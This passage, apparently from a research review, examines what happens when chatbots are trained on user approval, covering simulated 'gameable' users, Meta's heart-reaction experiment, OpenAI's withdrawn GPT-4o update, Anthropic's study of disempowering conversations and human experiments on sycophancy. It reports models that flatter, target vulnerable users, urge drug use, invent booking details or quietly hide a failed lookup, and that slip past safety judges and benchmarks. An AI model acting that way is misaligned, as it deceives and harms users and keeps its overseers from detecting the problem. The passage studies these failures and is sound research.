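
The colour version answers the objection quite well, since a favourite colour has nothing to do with being gullible. The "gullible" label may even have slowed learning, because Williams and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model might be more careful with users labelled gullible. They also found that their judge sometimes counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only when it was told that the user was gullible. Without that information, the highest rate of harm it could measure was probably around 85%.

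But half of the users in each of these versions were gameable, and the share matters a lot when cues are weak. Suppose a harmful reply gains as many points with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It then raises the expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them than among other users is enough. When only 2% are, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. Favourite colour would meet that threshold because the team made it a perfect cue, but a worried tone or a remark about loneliness probably wouldn't.

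The loss may be much smaller for milder replies. If other users dislike flattery only a tenth as much as gameable users like it, a cue five times as common among gameable users as among others is enough. Targeted flattery therefore seems easier to learn than targeted encouragement to take heroin. The woman asking about her brother would give a chatbot several such cues if she wrote that she felt alone and wanted somebody on her side.

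Williams and colleagues make a more careful claim in the version of the paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025 than in the first version. They write that training *can* teach a model to target gameable users, and that this partly depends on how easy those users are to identify.

### Safety data and filters

One possible remedy is to continue safety training while the chatbot learns from users. The team added examples from two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using the better of two replies as a good example and the other as a bad one. This had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. A likely reason is that the safety examples don't conflict with those from user feedback, since a chatbot can refuse the dangerous requests in a safety dataset and still encourage a dependent user to gamble.

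Another remedy is to remove bad conversations before training on them. An outside judge can see that a chatbot shouldn't recommend heroin, however much the user liked the reply. The team used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tried four kinds of filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a longer instruction with a written set of principles, which the team calls a constitution;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 discarded;
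- the general instruction again, but with harmful conversations added to the bad examples instead of discarded.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. Using the finer harm score together with the extra bad examples did not give the benefits of both.

In booking assistance, filtering changed the form of the deception. One user was thinking of buying a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot's lookup failed. The original chatbot mentioned a technical hiccup and offered to try again. After ordinary training on user feedback, the chatbot invented dates and a price of $50. After training with a filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a pass. It made no false claim about the festival, but the user never learned that the lookup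 had failed and might have left thinking she had changed her own mind.

This is probably the study's most important result about influence, because the filter removed an easily detected way of earning good ratings but left one that works by changing what the user wants to do. A user given a false confirmation will find out when she arrives at the restaurant, but a user who has lost interest in going has no reason to complain, and an outside reader might take the reply for considerate advice.

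The judge let much of the discouragement through, as it did with the subtle nudges in action-advice. It did so even though it had access to the failed tool calls and the team had told it explicitly that hiding an error from the user is a form of deception.

Filtering failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions. There the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, and those it missed were far less problematic than the chatbot's average output. The chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies, even though it trained only on borderline cases that the judge considered harmless. Among the replies that passed the filter, the slightly more encouraging ones presumably still got better ratings. A chatbot can learn from this that more encouragement is better, and then write replies more encouraging than the filter would have allowed.

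A company could instead run the filter on the finished product and block harmful replies before users see them. The results suggest this would work fairly well for therapy-talk and poorly for bookings.

### What standard safety tests picked up

Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on three of the public benchmarks that developers often use to detect sycophancy and toxicity. The first measures how much a chatbot's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution shifts when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the third, which measures toxicity, the chatbot completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Higher scores are worse on all three.

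| Chatbot | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

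The benchmarks detected some of the changes in behavior. Two scores rose by half for the therapy chatbot trained only on gameable users, and the political chatbot became more sycophantic about quiz answers. But these changes are modest for chatbots that had learned to endorse theft and political violence, and the booking chatbot's scores did not change at all after it learned to lie.

The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored slightly better than the original. That makes sense, because a quiz question contains nothing to suggest that a gameable user is asking. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular cue triggers. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this one came from ordinary ratings. Safety data made the scores even more misleading, because it more than halved two of them without reducing harmful behaviour in therapy-talk.

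A developer could do better by having a language model review samples of the training conversations, which contain the triggering cues. An outside auditor without access to those conversations couldn't run this check. The check would also detect only overt harm, because the judges that failed to flag discouraging replies during filtering would fail to flag them here too.

### Reasons the chatbot gave for harmful advice

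To see how a trained chatbot would reason about its advice, the team also took one trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of the simulated users were gameable and told it to think in a hidden scratchpad before replying. They instructed it to state its goals and keep asking why it had them until it reached the root of its motivation. Training had not involved a scratchpad, so it had not directly rewarded this reasoning.

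In one case, a restaurant owner called Pedro had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid he would lose his job because he was so exhausted. When the notes described him as open to other ways of handling stress, the chatbot planned to help him see the dangers of relapse, and did so. When they described him as dependent on its guidance, the chatbot wrote in its scratchpad that the drug was the only way for him to keep his job, and told him to take a small hit.

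The scratchpads almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The team tried to make such justifications as difficult as possible by writing a prompt in which thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. Only one of 20 sampled responses advised against taking it. In some scratchpads, the model wrote that the doctors were wrong. In another, it misread the prompt and wrote that the user would die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this pattern RL-induced motivated reasoning (RL is reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do.

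Openly hostile reasoning was rare, though in one scratchpad the chatbot wrote that its root motive was control over the user's life. In another case, the chatbot had encouraged a woman to buy a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, but had advised similar people against such purchases. When an apparent observer asked why, it said it had adapted to her traits and defended doing so.

These scratchpads look like evidence of intent, as Carroll, Chan and their co-authors define it, because they contain plans for affecting the user. But other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as the team acknowledges. In Pedro's scratchpad, the chatbot planned to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back to therapy, although training had rewarded only a single rating of a single reply, not return visits. The chatbot may have drawn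 this motive from ordinary text about manipulative therapists.

The instructions probably also shaped the reasoning. They began with a statement that the chatbot was there to help its patient and then required a justification, so it is unsurprising that the chatbot justified its advice as help. The team also reports examples rather than counts for most of these patterns. Even so, the results suggest that a developer who monitored a chatbot's reasoning for malice could easily miss the problem, since most of the reasoning would express concern for the user.

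### Fixed ratings and short conversations

Williams and colleagues used simulated users because, they explain, repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real users and collecting feedback would be very expensive and could raise ethical problems. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback produced models that misled human evaluators, as a sign that the effect is not limited to simulations. Their main defence is that the simulated ratings need to be realistic for only a small minority of users, because a chatbot can learn to identify and target that minority.

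That defence is reasonable, but it also requires the minority to give enough feedback for the model to learn the pattern. In the simulation, every conversation gets a score, whereas Han and colleagues reported that only about one message in a thousand on Meta's chatbot got a heart. If 2% of users are gameable and they react as rarely as everyone else, a million messages yield about 20 reactions from them. A company with a billion messages would have 20,000, which may be enough, while a small company might have too few.

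The chatbot takes only one or two turns in each conversation, which leaves no time for influence that builds up over weeks. The team tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues, which concerns long horizons.

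The most serious limitation for studying value shift is that the simulated users' values hardly change. A user's instructions fix what she wants before the conversation starts. In therapy-talk and political-questions, she rates one reply and the conversation ends, so the chatbot can raise its rating only by appealing to desires she already has. In action-advice, her experience can affect her later ratings, but that is a change in her behaviour and mood over two turns rather than in her values. The transplant patient enjoyed a day without pills, but the simulation doesn't represent whether he came to care less about his health.

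Williams and colleagues called what they observed "feedback gaming" because the chatbots mostly exploited flaws in the way users gave ratings, without altering the users themselves. Earlier researchers had written of "feedback tampering", but the team thought that term better suited deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing users' preferences or values.

To test for value shift, researchers would need simulated users whose standards for rating replies can change in response to what a chatbot tells them. They could then compare a chatbot trained on these users with one trained on users whose standards stay fixed, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering suggests.

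### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) later applied similar training to persuasive writing in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The models were given real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles to write from. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

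For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The simplest form of training taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. A second form, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught it to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. GPT-4o then compared the finished texts with the source material and flagged false or harmful content, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy. The table gives results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model's texts no better than the original model's.

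| Task and model | Win rate after training | Behaviour flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
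| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The models made false claims despite instructions to stay truthful, though the claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article gave at least 78. The audience saw only the finished texts, so it could not penalize false details, just as users in the booking-assistance setting could not see the error message.

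El and Zou conclude that competitive success consistently makes models' behaviour less safe and honest, but their data support a weaker claim. Most of the increases are large only as percentages of a small starting rate. If each test product yielded one pitch, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The only increase in the table clearly too large for chance is in Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation, which rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. The consistency of the results is still some evidence of an overall increase, since flagged behaviour rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both models, both training methods and all five kinds of harm.

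The link between winning and deceiving is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback and the rise from Qwen trained with the simpler method. In sales, text feedback increased Qwen's flagged pitches by 40% but hardly improved its win rate.

El and Zou also tested their results on real people, which may be the study's best contribution. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time. A language model simulating customers can therefore predict average human preferences quite closely, at least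 for electronics. This makes it more plausible that training on simulated approval resembles training on real approval.

The comparison does not cover the gameable users in therapy-talk, whose ratings nobody has checked against those of real people in distress. El and Zou's models also had no information about who would read their texts, so they could learn only what appealed to a majority, not how to target one reader. Their participants chose between descriptions once, and the study did not test whether people who preferred the trained version did so because of its false claims.

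## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published evidence from chatbots that people were already using. This evidence is useful because simulated raters cannot show how real users react to a chatbot trained on their approval. Meta ran a randomized experiment, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update, and Anthropic compared how users rated different kinds of conversation. Only Meta's experiment comes close to isolating the effect of training on approval, but Anthropic's data relate more directly to users' beliefs and values.

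### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted return visits. If the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These estimates adjust for first-day usage, but they don't show that better replies brought people back. Somebody who already enjoys chatting with a machine would probably both send hearts and return.

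The team then checked whether its reward model could predict real reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But the reward model was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so the team expected it to improve mainly tone and style.

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to a version and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

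| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction says the gain in hearts came without a loss of helpfulness or safety, which is too generous. If the helpfulness scores follow the usual formula for reward models, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would choose the original version's reply over the 0.3 version's about 56% of the time, a modest but real loss. Safety violations also rose, by about the same amount at both weights.

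The gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. Users sent about 1,000 hearts per million prompts with the original version, 1,097 with a weight of 0.1 and 1,280 with a weight of 0.3. Han and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about 19% to 37% for the larger gain and under 1% to about 19% for the smaller one. They treat every prompt as independent, although Meta randomized users rather than prompts. If a few people send most of the hearts, the true uncertainty is larger, and the smaller gain might not be distinguishable from chance.

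Farewells became more common because people often send a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so Shapira's covariance formula would predict more farewells. The 0.3 version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

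Still, farewells can explain only a small part of the 28%. If a message with "bye" earns twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Among the most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The woman's question about her brother falls into one of these areas.

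It is hard to say whether the new tone served people worse. One of the replies the reward model scored highest, written in street slang, told a user that he had a future beyond "the thug life" and could choose a different path. When another user said the day was going badly, the original version offered sympathy and ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The heart-trained version left out that question and ended with reassurance and a list of resources. A person who wanted to talk might well have preferred the question.

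The versions differed only in one weight and Meta assigned users at random, so this is good evidence that training on approval changed the chatbot and that users approved more of the result. The losses are harder to interpret. Helpfulness made up 70% of the total weight in the original version but only about 54% in the 0.3 version. Any added objective would have reduced its share, so some of the loss may come from that reduction rather than from training on approval specifically. A fourth version, trained with an unrelated objective at the same weight, would have separated the two effects.

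The experiment provides much less evidence about whether people changed. Users who sent more hearts may have changed, or they may simply have liked the replies better. Meta could have tested this by moving everyone to the same version afterwards and checking whether the groups still reacted differently. The team also measured positive tone rather than agreement, so its results don't show whether the chatbot more often told people they were right.

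### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 agreed with users excessively. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and had concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

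In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

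An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering reply one point below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.4 points. The candid reply still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. Leaving out any one change would have prevented the problem, so it makes little sense to single one out as responsible.

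OpenAI would have to train versions with and without the thumbs signal, keeping everything else the same, to measure what the signal contributed, as Meta did with hearts. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The incident fits the theory that training on approval produces sycophancy, but it does not show whether the cause was approval training or the other two changes.

The evidence is clearer that user approval influenced the decision to launch the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it, and the company's offline evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the evaluations required for launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and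 style. OpenAI launched it despite their impressions because users had reacted well.

So user approval helped to select the model as well as to train it. The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem, because they rewarded the same thing as the new training signal. This kind of selection can happen even if no reward model is trained on user ratings. It brought out a hidden incentive in Krueger's simulated recommender. Han and colleagues similarly recommend using the predicted rate of heart reactions to decide which models to release, but only together with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

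OpenAI made two sensible promises: to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to let problems with a model's personality or honesty block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Its plan to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction is harder to judge. Measuring satisfaction over months would penalize flattery that people grow tired of, but, as in the models of Carroll and colleagues, it would also reward making users easier to satisfy. If OpenAI measured satisfaction by return visits, for example, a person who came to depend on the chatbot would count as a success.

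### How users rate conversations that may distort their judgment

Neither company measured what its chatbot did to users' beliefs or values. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. By values they mean guiding principles that hold across situations, which is close to the sense relevant to value shift.

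A person's own values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the team mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to it. The table illustrates the three kinds of distortion using the woman and her brother. The rates for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
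|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant states as a fact that her brother never meant to repay her | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | It declares her brother a toxic person, and she takes its word for it | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | It writes the message that breaks off contact, and she sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In some severe cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed that intelligence services were persecuting the user, or that the user was a prophet. Mild potential was far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

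These rates are rough because language models classified the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard, because with four levels a random guess would meet it at least half the time. Small errors can also inflate the rates for rare categories. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases.

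Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. It was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having adopted a distorted value judgment or taken a distorted action.

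Some of the contrast in ratings comes from how the team identified actual distortion. Its signs of distorted actions and value judgments often include regret, as when a user wrote of a message drafted by Claude, "it wasn't me", and people who express regret will give worse ratings. Its signs of a distorted belief include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are close to praise. This makes it less certain that people like being misled until they see the results. The contrast still supports a narrower point that matters for training, which is that a user who has adopted a false belief has no reason to complain about it, so the developer cannot detect the problem from her ratings.

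The finding on value judgments probably rests on few cases. The team found no actual distortion of value judgments among the 1.5 million conversations, so it must be rare or hard to detect. A person whose values had shifted smoothly and without regret would show none of the signs the classifier looked for.

Timing may also explain part of the higher approval. After May 2025, conversations with distortion potential became more common and overall ratings were higher. The monthly share of thumbs-up ranged from 73% to 82% up to May and from 81% to 84% afterwards. If all the flagged conversations had come from June onwards and users had rated them like any others, about 83% would have received a thumbs-up, three points above the overall average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, but they compared the flagged conversations with a baseline for the whole period. Comparing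 conversations within the same month would control for timing.

### Different replies to the same person

Even a perfect comparison of conversations would not show what training rewards, because each user rated only the conversation she had, not the alternatives. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

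The team wrote 360 artificial conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each one, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported the distortion. The team then used best-of-N selection to see which replies the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much.

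This is weaker than one might expect from the thumbs data. On average, the preference model favoured neither kind of reply by much, so training on it would probably leave the behaviour roughly unchanged. However, large reward gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as Shapira's results on factual questions suggest. The paper gives several examples in which the preference model favoured the disempowering reply.

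In one example, an overwhelmed user had not eaten by the afternoon and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to stop working, eat something and then spend 45 minutes on a report. Another gave much the same advice but ended by asking what sounded more doable. The preference model scored the first reply almost one point higher, which under the usual formula means that raters would choose it over the second about 73% of the time. The judge classified only the first reply as disempowering.

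Many people would agree with the raters here. Somebody too hungry to think clearly may be better off with an instruction than with another question, and neither reply distorts her values in any obvious way. The team acknowledges that its judge was noisy and sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". A preference for the first reply is therefore poor evidence that raters reward harm.

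### Who gives ratings, and who wants to defer

Most people never press a feedback button, and those who do are not a random sample. Anthropic notes that users are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Pressing the button also sends the company the whole conversation, which may discourage people from giving feedback when the subject is private. For example, someone who regrets a message she sent her brother might not want to share the conversation that led to it.

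Such differences can make ratings differ even when satisfaction is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of users are happy with their conversations about software, and 70% with those about family. In software conversations, happy and unhappy users are equally likely to leave a rating, so 70% of ratings are thumbs-up. In family conversations, happy users are twice as likely as unhappy users to leave a rating, so 82% of ratings are thumbs-up.

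Self-selection among raters is a serious problem for estimating what users in general prefer. It matters less for predicting what a model would learn from the ratings, because a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings uses feedback from the same self-selected people. If users who are unhappy with personal advice don't rate it, the reward model will learn that users like such advice. Self-selection is then part of how training on approval goes wrong, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct it.

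Some users may want to defer to the chatbot, a possibility Sharma and colleagues also raise. In conversations with potential for value judgment distortion, users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely pushed back when they got one. Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily giving up their agency, not as victims of manipulation. The classifier for value judgments also detects delegation, so a higher approval rate may show only that people who ask for a verdict are pleased to get one.

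Delegation is too common to be a sign of harm by itself. In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers study roughly 250,000 conversations for each of several projects without seeing the conversations directly. A group at Stanford found that in more than half of Claude conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. In early results from a group at Oxford, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when Claude disagreed. Either side could be influencing the other, since friendly users may also draw out friendlier replies.

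Training is still a concern even when users want to defer to the assistant. If most ratings come from people who want the assistant to decide for them, training may make it more directive with people who only wanted help thinking. Showing that this happens would take an experiment like Meta's that measures distortion as an outcome. Controlled studies of agreeable models can test how agreeable replies affect people.

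### Changes over time

If a training loop were making Claude more disempowering, the problem should grow with each version. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential did become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

Sharma and colleagues rightly do not attribute the rise to these models. It continued over several months instead of happening all at once. Signs of vulnerable users also became much more common, perhaps because people had grown more comfortable confiding in Claude or because different people were leaving ratings. Better models may also have given users fewer coding failures to report, which would raise the share of other conversations. A change in topics cannot explain all of the rise, because it also occurred within high-risk topics.

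The paper also reports that topics such as mental health were most popular in the months when conversations about them were most often disempowering, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. These figures mean little because, over some 14 months, any two quantities that both rise will be strongly correlated, and a quantity that rises will be negatively correlated with one that falls. Software's share of the rated conversations fell throughout this period.

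### What developers do with user approval now

Sharma and colleagues report that human feedback still plays a central role in training after the first stage, although developers often add artificial examples based on written principles. In April 2026, Anthropic described one way of using user approval without rewarding it directly. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, the company first looked at when Claude gave in. It found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects.

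Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations containing the same kinds of pressure, such as a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. User approval did not affect the reward in this part of training.

Anthropic tested new models on conversations that users had shared through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It picked ones in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic makes no claim about the cause, because many other things changed between the two models. OpenAI has also reported progress, and its GPT-5 system card lists minimizing sycophancy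 among the model's significant advances.

Using feedback as a test seems safer than using it as a reward, because a conversation in which a user enjoyed being flattered then becomes an example of what to avoid. But the grader still has to recognize the problem. A copy of Claude grading Claude's advice could miss quiet discouragement, as the judge used by Williams and colleagues did, particularly if both copies have learned to treat it as tact.

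## Experiments on how people change after talking with agreeable models

Researchers can test whether the replies that people reward also change them by randomly assigning people to chatbots that behave differently and comparing the groups afterward. After such a conversation, the woman who asked about her brother might be in a better mood, believe something new about him, feel surer that she was right, or care about different things. Only the last of these could be a value shift.

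### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on quarrels, involving 2,405 people in the United States. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum's readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the user. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the user's behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.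 One version of the chatbot affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

The table shows how much higher or lower people in the sycophantic condition scored on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
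| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, probably because they already had a view of what had happened. In that experiment, average conviction was about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Willingness to apologize, take the initiative or change one's own behaviour averaged about 4.4 in the sycophantic group and 4.9 in the disapproving group, so even the sycophantic group leaned towards repair on average. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had used the disapproving chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one.

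Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. They therefore gave more approval to the behaviour that made people less willing to apologize. In Shapira's model, training amplifies this kind of reward gap.

A warm, humanlike tone did not significantly change the effect on people's judgments, so making a chatbot sound colder is unlikely to reduce it. People rated the advice more highly when they believed a human had written it, but it influenced them about as much when they believed an AI had.

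### Agreement or the absence of criticism

These experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much each chatbot changed people's conviction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would have rated their conviction at 4.7 without talking to a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot would then have raised it to 5.2, and the disapproving one would have lowered it to 4.2. If they would have rated it at 5.2 to begin with, the disapproving chatbot would have caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

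In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, tried to build a neutral chatbot by using a second pass through a language model to remove validating language from its replies. In one of the paper's studies, 1,099 people had a single conversation with a chatbot about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

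This result makes it more likely that disapproval caused part of the difference in the earlier experiments. It isn't a failed replication, because blame and perspective-taking are different from being convinced that you're right. A longer study in the same paper also supports this explanation. People were more certain of their views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to one that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than after talking to the neutral one.

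The woman loses a chance to reconsider if she asks a sycophantic chatbot instead of a frank friend, but the chatbot may make little difference if she would otherwise have kept the quarrel to herself.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared sycophantic advice with no advice. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or whether to support a policy that raised both incomes and prices. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases they then decided straight away, and in the rest they talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

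The standard chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the person's initial leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

They also tested a version instructed to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The gap shrank less than with the standard chatbot, and was not detectably different from the gap among people who had no conversation. So sycophancy influenced decisions, but the information in the standard chatbot's replies seems to have outweighed it. On tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot made people slightly more accurate. But in Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing experiment, an unmodified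 chatbot made people more confident without helping them find the answer.

This result weakens the claim that sycophantic advice always entrenches people's views, but it may not apply to the woman's quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had first seen each problem only minutes earlier, so their leanings were probably weak. Their opening message also gave the chatbot a fair summary of the problem, so it could raise points on both sides. The woman has been angry for some time, and the chatbot has only her account. In Cheng's experiments, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which is the information she most needs.

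Evidence on political attitudes is also mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models did not affect attitudes to four polarized issues, but models made explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes did.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice
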